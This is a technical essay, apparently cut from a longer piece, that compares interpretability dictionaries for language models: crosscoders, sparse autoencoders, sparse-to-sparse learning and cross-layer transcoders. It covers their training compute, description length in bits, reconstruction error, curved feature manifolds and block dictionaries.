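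| Locally masked | A few neighbouring layers | The same few layers | Saving on training |
| Before and after an MLP layer | The stream before the layer | The same stream and the layer's output | Finding what the layer adds |

The weakly causal design can simplify a circuit. Suppose a feature at layer 10 is active because of a concept already present at layer 1. With one SAE per layer, a researcher would have to trace the concept back through a copy at every layer in between. A weakly causal crosscoder reads the concept at layer 1 and has a direction for it at layer 10, so the researcher can connect the two features in one step. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a publicly downloadable collection of dictionaries for one of its open models, includes a set of weakly causal crosscoders trained on four layers of the residual stream.

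The strictly causal design comes closest to describing computation, but like an ordinary transcoder, it leaves out attention. One workaround is to hold the attention pattern fixed at the one the model used on a given prompt.

### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

The main experiment in the note by Lindsey and colleagues compares an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model with 18 SAEs, one per layer. They kept $\lambda$ fixed and varied the number of features and the length of training to find the best dictionary of each kind for a given amount of computation.

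With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, because merging left it more entries for other concepts.

But with an equal number of features, a crosscoder takes more computation to train than SAEs do. Each crosscoder feature reads from and writes to all 18 layers, while an SAE feature reads from and writes to only one. A crosscoder with 18,000 features therefore takes as much computation to train as 18 SAEs with 18,000 features each, or 324,000 SAE features in total.

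Lindsey and colleagues found that the SAEs used training compute more efficiently than the crosscoder. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much to reach the same loss. This still implies that the crosscoder merges many features that the SAEs learn separately, because each crosscoder feature takes 18 times as much compute to train as an SAE feature. If both were trained on the same number of tokens, a crosscoder using twice the compute would have only a ninth as many features as the SAEs combined.

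The loss may also be the wrong measure of how concisely a dictionary describes a whole model. Because it adds up the decoder norms, it penalizes a feature in every layer where the feature appears. It therefore measures how concisely the dictionary describes a typical single layer. A measure for the whole model should count the different features active on a token, each only once.

Lindsey and colleagues added up L0 over the 18 SAEs and found that the crosscoder used far fewer features for a given reconstruction error. This is partly because a concept active in all 18 layers adds 18 to the SAEs' total but only 1 to the crosscoder's. But the crosscoder can keep its reconstruction error low with so few features only if a single activation strength for each feature on each token fits many layers at once.

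In principle, researchers could get the same saving by grouping matching SAE features after training, but Lindsey and colleagues don't report trying it.

Local masks, which limit each crosscoder feature to a window of neighbouring layers, were tested as a way to reduce compute. The loss improved steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, and no width stood out as a good compromise between loss and compute. A masked crosscoder did about as well as a smaller unmasked one trained with the same compute.

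Weakly causal crosscoders needed three to four times as many features as acausal ones to reach the same loss. They took more compute to train than SAEs but less than acausal crosscoders. Better software could change this ranking, because most features are inactive on any given token and an efficient program can skip them when decoding. Weakly causal crosscoders would gain the most because most of their computation is in the decoder, and Lindsey and colleagues think they might then need less compute than SAEs for the same loss.

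### Features that spread and drift

Lindsey and colleagues also checked which layers the crosscoder's features appear in, using a random sample of 50. Most features had their largest decoder norm at one layer, and the norm fell on either side. For some it fell abruptly, but many still had a substantial norm in most or all layers.

Features' directions also change from layer to layer, which Lindsey and colleagues call feature drift. Most are much more stable than chance would predict, but they still drift substantially, even between layers where the decoder norm stays high. Directions can be much more stable than chance and still differ a lot, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and in a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity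 within a few hundredths of zero.

A concept's direction can drift from layer to layer, which is a good reason to use a crosscoder instead of one SAE shared by all the layers. Lindsey and colleagues mention that Yun and colleagues had trained a single dictionary in which each feature has the same direction at every layer. A crosscoder treats features at different layers as the same if they are active on the same tokens, even if their directions differ, so it can track a concept as it drifts.

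But drift also suggests that the merged entries leave something out. The residual stream carries vectors forward unchanged unless a layer writes to it, so a concept's direction can change only through such a write. Lindsey and colleagues found a likely cause by training a crosscoder to read the stream before an MLP layer and reconstruct both that stream and the layer's output. Its features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the layer, only in its output, and in both.

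For features in both places, the two directions had fairly low similarity on average, and the similarity varied a lot. MLP layers appear to pass on many concepts without transforming them, but in a new direction. This is close to the hypothetical case in which a layer erases a concept and rewrites it elsewhere, which a single crosscoder entry does not show.

The layer computes the features that appear only in its output. One of them responds to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its main inputs are features that each respond to one such word in particular contexts.

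The gradual rise in decoder norms also fits the hypothesis of cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly produce one feature. A model with 50 layers may need only a few steps for some calculations, so it could split a step between neighbouring layers that work almost in parallel. A dictionary trained on one layer at a time could miss such features.

But the norms can't establish that this happens. Suppose a feature has a decoder norm of 0.5 after layer 7 and 1 after layer 8. Each layer may have independently contributed half, or layer 7 may have produced the whole feature and layer 8 may have read it and doubled it. To find out which, a researcher could remove layer 7's contribution and check whether layer 8 still adds its half. Lindsey and colleagues agree that a confident answer would ideally take circuit analysis, which they didn't do here.

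They didn't systematically test whether people can interpret the features either. Their impression was that crosscoder features are about as interpretable as SAE features, and that those that peak at one layer resemble the features of an SAE trained on that layer.

### Factorized masked crosscoders

Later results are less favorable. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of four models, the largest being Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoders used BatchTopK with an average of 64 active features.

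Instead of relying on decoder norms, they measured which layers a feature's strength depends on. They hid one layer at a time from the encoder, setting its activations to zero, and recorded the average proportional change in the strength of each feature $i$, which they call $S_i^\ell$. They then calculated its functional coherence:

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}$$

This number is 1 if the feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. If hiding one layer changes the strength by 80% and hiding each of the other seven changes it by 10%, the result is $1.5/0.8$, or about 1.9.

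The features of an ordinary crosscoder trained on Pythia-410M had an average functional coherence of about 2, while the same formula applied to decoder norms gave more than 7. So features that seem to span almost every layer typically get their strength from only about two layers.

Demou and colleagues seem to go too far in treating this as a failure to learn cross-layer features. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so reading a concept at one layer may be enough to detect it in all eight. A weakly causal crosscoder reads one layer by design, so it would always score 1. The result does show that decoder norms are a poor guide to where a feature's strength comes from.

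The evidence about quality is more worrying. In six classification tasks, such as identifying a programming language or the topic of a news story, Demou and colleagues picked the single feature that best separated the classes and scored it by F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100. Ordinary crosscoders scored 13 to 18 points below SAEs on the three larger models, but slightly above them on GPT-2 Small. Crosscoders also had higher reconstruction error on all four models. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage, because a limit of 64 active features allows an SAE 64 for one layer but a crosscoder only 64 across all eight.

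Demou and colleagues made two changes to the design. One is factorization. In an ordinary crosscoder, nothing connects a feature's directions at different layers. The factorized version builds all the directions from a shared stock of $R$ patterns. In its simpler form, number $j$ in the direction that feature $i$ reads at layer $\ell$ is

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} A_{jr}\,B_{ir}\,C_{\ell r}$$

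Here $A_{jr}$ comes from the direction of pattern $r$, $B_{ir}$ is how much feature $i$ uses the pattern, and $C_{\ell r}$ is how strongly the pattern appears at layer $\ell$. The decoder has the same structure but its own values. The main experiments use a more flexible form, in which a layer pattern's effect can vary by feature.

The other change is masking. For each token, training hides each layer from the encoder with a probability of 5%, but the decoder still has to rebuild it. With eight layers, at least one is missing on about a third of tokens, so relying on a single layer becomes risky. These were the results on Gemma 2 2B:

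| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.58 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 3.29 | 51.2 |
| Factorized crosscoder | 2.03 | 81.9 |
| Factorized and masked crosscoder | 2.07 | 73.0 |

Across the four models, the new crosscoders had roughly 25 to 50% lower reconstruction error than ordinary ones and took less than 10% longer to train. On the smaller models, they also matched or beat the SAEs, or came very close.

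It is less clear why the new design works. On Pythia-410M, factorization alone didn't raise functional coherence, while adding masking roughly doubled it. Yet the version without masking had the highest F1 on all four models, so reading from more layers can't explain why the features were better at classification.

Masking may still make features easier to interpret. Demou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the tokens that most strongly activated each feature and asked whether they shared a meaning or only a surface pattern. For Gemma 2 2B, it classified 405 of the ordinary crosscoder's 16,384 features as having a shared meaning, compared with 3,319 features in the factorized and masked crosscoder. On the other models, the increase was threefold to thirteenfold. Features that drew on many layers included some for US states and cities and for verbs of advocacy, while those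 that depended on one layer included detectors for digits and closing brackets.

Even with the new design, surface patterns outnumbered shared meanings on every model, and Demou and colleagues warn that the judge doesn't always tell the two apart reliably. They report the judge's counts only for the two kinds of crosscoder, so we still don't know how readable crosscoder features are compared with SAE features. Their ordinary crosscoders also lacked the penalty on decoder norms that Lindsey and colleagues used, and each main result comes from a single training run.

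Factorization could also shorten the dictionary itself. In the main experiments, Demou and colleagues gave the factorized and ordinary crosscoders the same number of weights. When they used an eighth as many weights on Pythia-410M, reconstruction error rose by about 40% with the simpler form of factorization and more than doubled with the flexible one.

### Linking separate dictionaries

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, take a different approach. They keep a separate dictionary at each layer and train its features to predict the features of the next layer:

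1. At each layer, a dictionary with 64 active features learns to predict the next layer's residual stream. The last one learns to predict the model's output probabilities.
2. The limit drops to 32 active features. The last dictionary trains again on the output probabilities, after which its weights stay fixed.
3. The dictionary one layer earlier makes its prediction of the stream, and the fixed dictionary encodes that prediction into features. Training reduces the difference between these features and the ones that the fixed dictionary finds in the model's real activations.
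4. The process repeats backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input.

Kaneko and colleagues compared this with seven other methods on eight models, again with Gemma 2 2B as the largest. To measure how cleanly features connect, they calculated how strongly each feature's write direction lines up with the directions that the next layer's features read. They then took the share of the total that goes to the five strongest connections. They also replaced one layer's activations at a time with the dictionary's version and measured how far the output probabilities moved, as KL divergence. Finally, they removed the most active features to see how much further the output moved. On GPT-2 Large they found:

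| Method | Share of the five strongest connections | Change in output from using the dictionary | Further change from removing the most active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.231 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.344 | 0.067 | 0.161 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.545 | 0.046 | 0.229 |

The crosscoder did better than the SAEs on every measure here, and sparse-to-sparse learning did better still. Sparse-to-sparse learning took 3.2 hours to train, compared with 2.1 for the SAEs and 6.2 for the cross-layer transcoder. Kaneko and colleagues don't report a training time for the crosscoder.

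The figures for connections are weaker evidence than the other two columns, because the training objective is very similar to what they measure. When Kaneko and colleagues trained a direct map from one layer's features to the next, without going through the residual stream, the average share over the eight models rose to 0.766. They found that the map itself can capture the change between layers, so the features need not describe the activations well. The results for the output avoid this problem, but an SAE also trained on the model's output came close on GPT-2 Large, with a change of 0.049.

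Kaneko and colleagues found more independent support in steering experiments, where they strengthened or weakened features to change the sentiment or truthfulness of a model's output. They adjusted each method so that it moved the output probabilities by the same amount. Sparse-to-sparse learning had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task.

Another of the seven methods used a single encoder for all layers and a separate decoder for each. It did worse than the ordinary SAEs on every measure in the table. Drift would lead us to expect this, because a shared encoder has to read a feature in the same direction at every layer.

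BatchTopK did less well in their tests. It did not improve on top-k in their SAEs, and it made sparse-to-sparse learning worse, raising the change in output on GPT-2 Large from 0.046 to 0.052. They suspect that a varying number of features is a poor match for a target that always has 32.

The links between layers show changes that a crosscoder would hide by giving a concept one entry. In GPT-2 Large, a feature for positive evaluations had a clear successor at each layer from 14 to 17, while a feature for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it. Kaneko and colleagues haven't yet tested with human readers whether linked features share a meaning. In a preliminary check, a language model judged their linked pairs consistent more often than pairs from the SAE trained on outputs.

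This extra detail makes the description much longer. With 32 active features at each of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers, the description of a single token has 1,152 entries, and a concept that persists through the whole model appears 36 times.

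## Counting the length of the description and what it leaves out

A crosscoder needs far fewer entries per token than a separate dictionary at every layer, but the length of the description also depends on how many bits each entry takes. Identifying one feature out of a million takes more bits than identifying one out of a thousand, and recording its strength precisely takes more bits than recording it roughly. The dictionary is also needed to make sense of the list.

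In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) worked out how to measure description length for SAEs. Following the minimum description length principle from statistics, they prefer the explanation that takes the fewest bits to send among those that are accurate enough.

### Sending activations to a friend

Suppose someone wants to send a model's activations to a friend who will accept small errors. For each token, they send a list of the active features and their strengths. They also send the decoder once, so the friend can turn the lists back into activations without needing the encoder.

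If $L_0$ features are active out of a dictionary of $D$, the list for one token takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where $B$ is the number of bits for each strength and $\log_2 D$ is the number needed to name a feature. Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this to a publicly available SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 7 bits per strength, and compared it with two extremes:

| What the sender uses | Features in the dictionary | Active per token | Bits per token |
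|---|---|---|---|
| The SAE | 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 |
| No dictionary, just the 768 activations | None | 768 | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 1 | 13,993 |

The SAE's description is the shortest, but the comparison slightly favors it because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two descriptions lose nothing.

The last figure looks like a mistake. Naming one of the $50{,}257^{128}$ entries takes 1,999 bits, and 13,993 is 7 times that, but the formula adds 7 bits rather than multiplying by 7. Adding gives 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the SAE's description but much shorter than the raw activations.

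The better objection to the third option is the size of its dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues mostly ignore the decoder because its length stays fixed while the lists grow with the amount of text. That is reasonable for an SAE but not for a lookup table. A table covering a billion tokens needs only 30 bits to name an entry, but every entry is a full set of activations that the friend uses only once.

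Besides a short description, they require independent additivity, which means that a person should be able to understand each feature separately and then combine the explanations. A linear decoder meets this condition because it only adds up directions. A more complicated decoder might compress the activations further, but the reader would then have to check how the active features interact.

### Why a lower L0 can take more bits

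The formula is an upper bound. If the friend knows how often each feature is active, the sender can use short codes for common events and long ones for rare events. Reporting whether a feature is active then takes an average of only 0.08 bits per token if the feature is active on 1% of tokens.

With this kind of code, Ayonrinde and colleagues show that reducing L0 can make a description longer. Take two concepts, A and B, that are simply present or absent. An SAE can learn one feature for each. Or it can learn three, for "A without B", "B without A" and "both", so that only one is ever active at a time. The three-feature version always has the lower L0. These are the costs if A and B are each present on 10% of tokens:

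| Tokens with both A and B | L0, two features | Bits, two features | L0, three features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 9% (nearly always together) | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.60 |

A third feature for A and B together wastes bits when A and B are independent, but is worth having when they nearly always occur together. It lowers L0 in both cases, so someone who only minimises L0 will keep splitting concepts into narrower combinations. Earlier work on SAEs had found dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts.

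Description length and L0 also rank features differently when concepts form a hierarchy. Every bird is an animal, so a sender could first report whether a token concerns an animal and, only if it does, whether that animal is a bird. This always takes fewer bits than separate features for "bird" and "other animal", but it has a higher L0, because both the "animal" and "bird" features are active for birds. The difference in bits can be tiny, though. If 10% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, the description length falls from 0.573 bits per token to 0.569.

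For a similar reason, widening a dictionary eventually stops shortening the lists. Each doubling adds one bit to the name of every active feature. The GPT-2 SAE has 65 active features per token, so doubling its dictionary adds 65 bits per token, about as many as it takes to list three features. Doubling therefore shortens the lists only if it reduces the number of active features to 62 or fewer.

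The only experiment in the paper uses MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs of many widths and sparsities, kept those that reached the same reconstruction error, rounded the feature strengths to about 5 bits and calculated the length of each description. Narrow dictionaries with many active features learned dots and small fragments. Very wide ones with few active features learned nearly whole digits, much like memorised examples. The dictionary that gave the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

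The result is appealing, but it comes from images of digits, which are very different from the activations of a language model. The method also takes a lot of compute because it requires training many dictionaries to choose one. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest putting the length into the training objective instead. The loss in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) is roughly the sum of three penalties: one for the error, one for the strengths, and one that grows with the number of dictionary entries used at all.

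### An invented count for a crosscoder

The same count works for crosscoders. In a hypothetical example, a model has 18 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. One researcher trains a separate SAE on each layer, each with 16,384 features, 50 of them active on any token. Another trains a single crosscoder on all 18 layers, with 16,384 features, 200 of them active on any token. Naming a feature takes 14 bits and giving its strength takes 8.

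The SAEs use $18 \times 50 \times 22 = 19{,}800$ bits per token and the crosscoder uses $200 \times 22 = 4{,}400$. The raw activations, at 8 bits per number, would take 110,592 bits.

The crosscoder's dictionary contains $16{,}384 \times 18 \times 768$ numbers, because each feature has a direction at every layer. At 16 bits each, that is about 3.6 billion bits. Together, the 18 SAEs have 18 times as many features, but each feature has a direction at only one layer, so their dictionaries have the same total length. Demou and colleagues make the same point about the weights of crosscoders and stacks of SAEs.

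| Bits per token | 18 SAEs | One crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Names and strengths | 19,800 | 4,400 |
| Share of the dictionary over a million tokens | 3,624 | 3,624 |
| Total over a million tokens | 23,424 | 8,024 |
| Share of the dictionary over a billion tokens | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Total over a billion tokens | 19,804 | 4,404 |

The dictionary nearly doubles the length of the crosscoder's description over a million tokens, but is a negligible part of the length over a billion. In both cases, merging features shortens the lists but not the dictionary.

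The sender could shorten the lists further, because the order of the active features carries no information. Specifying a set of 200 features out of 16,384 takes about 1,550 bits instead of 2,800. The crosscoder then needs about 3,150 bits per token and the SAEs about 15,900, which is 5 times as many instead of 4.5.

The result depends heavily on the choice of 200 active crosscoder features, which assumes that each one replaces four and a half active SAE features on average. If every concept were present at all 18 layers, 50 features might be enough. If no concept were shared between layers, the crosscoder would need 900 and save nothing. The saving that Lindsey and colleagues found was at equal reconstruction error, which is an essential condition.

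### Paying for the reconstruction error

A dictionary can always shorten its lists by reconstructing the activations less accurately. To compare two dictionaries fairly, the sender has to correct both reconstructions to the same accuracy and count the bits this takes.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the description length with four parts: which features are active, their strengths, the correction for what the features leave out, and each token's share of the dictionary. If the leftover error in some direction has variance $\lambda$ and the tolerated error is $\delta$, the correction takes about $\tfrac12\log_2(\lambda/\delta)$ bits, or none if $\lambda$ is no more than $\delta$.

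In the invented example there are $18 \times 768 = 13{,}824$ numbers to correct per token. Suppose the SAEs are just accurate enough to need no correction, and that the crosscoder's error is spread evenly over all the numbers:

| Crosscoder's squared error compared with the SAEs' | Bits to correct it | Crosscoder's lists plus correction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 4,400 |
| 2 times | 6,912 | 11,312 |
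| 4 times | 13,824 | 18,224 |
| 5 times | 16,049 | 20,449 |

At five times the error, the crosscoder's description is longer than the SAEs' 19,800 bits.

Real crosscoders may be close to the point where the saving disappears. Demou and colleagues didn't count bits, but they found that an ordinary crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had about twice the error of SAEs, which allows a rough estimate. With 64 active features in each dictionary at 22 bits per feature, and assuming SAEs of the same size, the crosscoder saves about 9,860 bits per token on the lists. Correcting its larger error across eight layers of 2,304 numbers takes about 9,750 bits, which nearly cancels the saving. A looser tolerance would help the crosscoder, and so would errors concentrated in a few directions, which take fewer bits to correct. Still, I wouldn't assume that a crosscoder gives a shorter description until someone has counted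 the bits needed to correct its error.

The count also requires a decision about how much error is acceptable. Fel and colleagues set their tolerance by rounding the activations of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, more and more coarsely and checking when simple classifiers trained on those activations began to fail. Performance at recognising and outlining objects hardly dropped until about 20% of the variance was gone. Estimating depth was more sensitive, and needed an error of 10% or less to keep 95% of its accuracy.

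### What the error contains

Random noise takes more bits to describe than any other kind of error, so if the leftover has structure, a better dictionary could probably describe it in fewer bits. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, mention two reasons SAEs might miss structure. There may be an enormous number of very rare concepts, or SAEs may be designed around wrong assumptions about how models store concepts.

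A single direction can also distort what a dictionary learns. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of crosscoders trained on layers 12 and 16 of the language model Pythia-1.4B. When training was repeated from another random start, only 2.7% of the 50 most important features matched. Separately storing each layer's position along its direction of greatest variation, which takes two extra numbers per token, raised this to 93%. Using a random direction instead raised it only to 3.3%.

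Two reconstructions with errors of the same size can also lose different information. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for sentiment and one for tense. If one reconstruction distorts only the sentiment coordinate and another distorts only the tense coordinate by the same amount, they have equal squared error and can have equal L0, but the first is more useful for studying tense and the second for studying sentiment.

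Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs to protect this kind of information. The training fits linear predictors to the original activations and again to the reconstructions, and adds a penalty when their predictions differ. The targets are random, so the method doesn't favour any particular concept. On one layer of GPT-2 Small, the penalty reduced these differences by 10.6 to 11.4% in three pairs of training runs, without increasing reconstruction error.

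The new SAEs did clearly better on 67 to 69% of random targets, while the ordinary ones did better on 9 to 10%. When Deshpande inserted the new SAEs' reconstructions into GPT-2, the model's predictions on ordinary text changed slightly less than with ordinary SAEs. But its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a standard test in which it has to work out from a sentence which of two people received something. In a separate test on one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, predictors that could use only five features also did slightly worse with the new SAE.

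A short description with a small error can still omit what a later task needs. The error allowed when counting bits has to be measured on something that matters, such as the model's predictions on a particular task, and different choices of what to measure may favour different dictionaries.

### Curved concepts

Some concepts can't be described as a single direction with a strength. The activations for days of the week, for example, form a loop, as the days themselves do. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such shapes, which researchers call feature manifolds, in Llama 3.1 8B for days, years, temperatures and colours. Gradually moving the activations from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" also changed the model's predictions gradually, so the shapes affect what the model does.

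A loop lies in a plane, so two or three directions could describe it, with the same few features active for each day. Alternatively, a dictionary could tile the loop, using a different feature for each stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on one layer of the model and found a messy mixture of the two. Each curved concept used many more features than it has dimensions, and these features overlapped. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others responded to the decade. A person looking at one of these features alone would not guess that it is part of a timeline.

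This helps to explain why larger dictionaries split features, and it may also explain part of the instability between training runs, since there are many equally good ways to tile a loop. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some of the shapes afterwards by looking at which features tend to be active together or to exclude each other, though they regard this method as a workaround. The shapes they found included an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

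Michaud and colleagues studied what happens as dictionaries grow. In their model, training divides a fixed number of features among concepts. One feature is enough for a concept that is either present or absent, but each feature added to a curved concept reduces the error a little more. The outcome depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on a curved concept with $n$ features is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$.

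If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the loss on common concepts falls quickly, and a dictionary with ten times as many features covers about ten times as many concepts. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number of concepts covered grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

where $N$ is the number of features. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times as large covers only 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation only the most common concept was curved, and a dictionary of 100 million features covered just 3 million concepts. The curve absorbed the other 97 million features. That also makes every list longer, because naming one of 100 million features takes about 5 bits more than naming one of 3 million.

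Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this badly. When they trained small SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept improving up to dozens of features. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which may be more realistic, the loss stopped improving early. Bhalla and colleagues show that tiling is common in a language model, but not that it escalates as dictionaries grow.

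### Blocks instead of single directions

One way to handle curved concepts is to change what a feature can respond to. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use features that are quadratic in the activations. A simple one takes the dot product of the activations with each of two directions, squares both and adds them:

$$z = (w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2$$

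If the two directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the feature has the same value everywhere on a circle in their plane, so a single feature can respond to every day of the week. Its value doesn't indicate which day it is, and is the same for $x$ and $-x$. Dooms and colleagues report that features combining several directions reconstruct language model activations better. They also argue that description length is a suitable measure for such features, because their weights can be added and compared without running any data through the model.

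Fel and colleagues instead group directions into blocks. Their dictionaries activate a whole block at once, with a number for each direction in it, so the sender names the block once instead of naming every direction. Specifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192, each with three directions, takes about 164 bits, while specifying the same 48 directions individually out of 24,576 takes about 497 bits.

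Larger blocks leave less error but need more numbers, so the best block size is the one with the lowest total bit count. Reconstruction error alone can't determine it, because error falls with every increase in block size, dictionary size or number of active blocks. Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on DINOv3 and found that blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions. The best size was usually two to four dimensions, although for one of their three designs it was sometimes a single direction, and they warn that the differences near the best size are small. When they allowed blocks up to 16 dimensions, a typical block still used only about three. This is the fullest bit count so far for this kind of dictionary, but it covers one layer of one vision model, and language models may store concepts differently.

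Blocks don't eliminate splitting either. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), Jerpelea and Ananthram tested blocks on artificial data with 128 known features, half of them curved. Blocks accounted for 77% of the features' variance on average, compared with 36% for an SAE. But some features still split, almost always between exactly two blocks that described complementary parts. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete for the same feature raised the share of curved features recovered well from 77% to 90%. Mixing blocks of different sizes should have shortened the description further, but four attempts to train such a mixture failed.

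Jerpelea and Ananthram also built a block crosscoder, which reads activations from two models and gives each block a separate set of directions for each model. This caused a problem that ordinary crosscoders don't have: a block can look like a concept shared by both models when it isn't. An ordinary feature has one strength, which both models share. A three-dimensional block has three numbers, so the first can represent one concept in one model while the second represents an unrelated concept in the other.

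They reduced the problem by reserving some blocks for each model in advance. They then trained a crosscoder on DINOv3 and CLIP, another vision model, with 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 reserved for each model. It explained 71% of the variance in DINOv3's activations and 66% in CLIP's. It recovered 82% of the blocks that a separate dictionary had found in DINOv3, but only 53% of those found in CLIP.

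The same problem could affect a block crosscoder trained on several layers of one model. A block might hold one concept at layer 3 and an unrelated one at layer 15. Merging them would lower the bit count, because the sender would name one block instead of two, but it would mislead anyone who read the block as a single concept.

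## Replacing a model's layers with a cross-layer transcoder

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is the strictly causal relative of the crosscoder. As well as using it to describe a model, researchers can replace all the model's MLP layers with it and run the result. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs for two Anthropic models, a small 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and used them to trace how the models produce particular words.

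### Equations, loss and size

Let $h'_\ell$ be the residual stream just before the MLP at layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ the MLP's output. A CLT has a separate set of features for each layer, with strengths $z_\ell$:

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h'_\ell\big), \qquad \hat m_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z_k$$

JumpReLU sets a feature's score to zero unless it exceeds that feature's threshold. The CLT predicts the MLP output at layer $\ell$ by summing the contributions of active features from that layer and all earlier layers. In a 20-layer model, a feature that reads at layer 3 has 18 directions, one for each MLP output from layer 3 to layer 20.

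Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|m_\ell - \hat m_\ell\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|d_{\ell,i}\|_2\,z_{\ell,i}\big),$$

where $d_{\ell,i}$ is all of a feature's directions joined end to end. The penalty therefore uses the overall norm, not the sum of norms in the basic crosscoder. The experimenter chooses $\lambda$ and $c$. The tanh function rises almost in proportion at first and then levels off at 1. If the product inside the brackets is 0.1, the feature costs about 0.1; at 1 it costs 0.76, at 3 it costs 0.995, and at 6 practically 1. Once a feature is clearly active, making it stronger is nearly free, so the penalty comes close to counting active features.

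Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes, starting at 300,000 features. These were the largest:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Average features active on a token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The extra directions make CLTs large and increase the compute needed to train them. Barez and colleagues count $L$ encoder matrices and $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices in a CLT for a model with $L$ layers. A 20-layer model therefore needs 230 matrices, compared with 40 for a separate transcoder at each layer with the same number of features. A 96-layer model needs 4,752, compared with 192. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100,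 an Nvidia data-centre chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours.

### Running the replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with the CLT's predictions in place of every MLP output. Attention works as usual. The CLT was trained on the original model's activations, but here its errors at earlier layers change the residual stream it takes as input at later ones, so errors can compound from layer to layer.

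With the 10-million-feature CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original 18-layer model's on about 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text because Ameisen and colleagues filtered out what they call "boring" tokens. They drew passages at random from a public dataset and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The match rate rose with the number of features, and CLTs beat per-layer transcoders with the same total number.

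Matching the original model's top token on half of the prompts is far better than chance, given a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. But on the other half, an explanation drawn from the replacement model would be for a different word than the one the original model chose. Barez and colleagues also point out that the test used short passages and a small model, and that agreement on the top token doesn't measure how the other probabilities compare.

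### Exact agreement on one prompt

To study the original model's actual choice, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt. They record where each attention head attends, every MLP output, and the numbers by which the model's normalisation steps divide the stream to keep its size under control.
2. They run the CLT on the recorded activations and subtract its predictions from the real MLP outputs. The differences are error terms, one vector for each layer and token.
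3. They put the CLT in place of the MLP layers, hold attention and normalisation at their recorded values, and add the error terms as constants.

The local replacement model now exactly reproduces every activation at every layer's output, as well as the final probabilities. This is no evidence that the features describe the computation, because the error terms would make the match exact with any dictionary. Suppose one coordinate of an MLP's output is 5. If the CLT predicts 3.8, the error term is 1.2 and the total is 5. If a useless CLT always predicted 0, the error term would be 5 and the total would still be 5.

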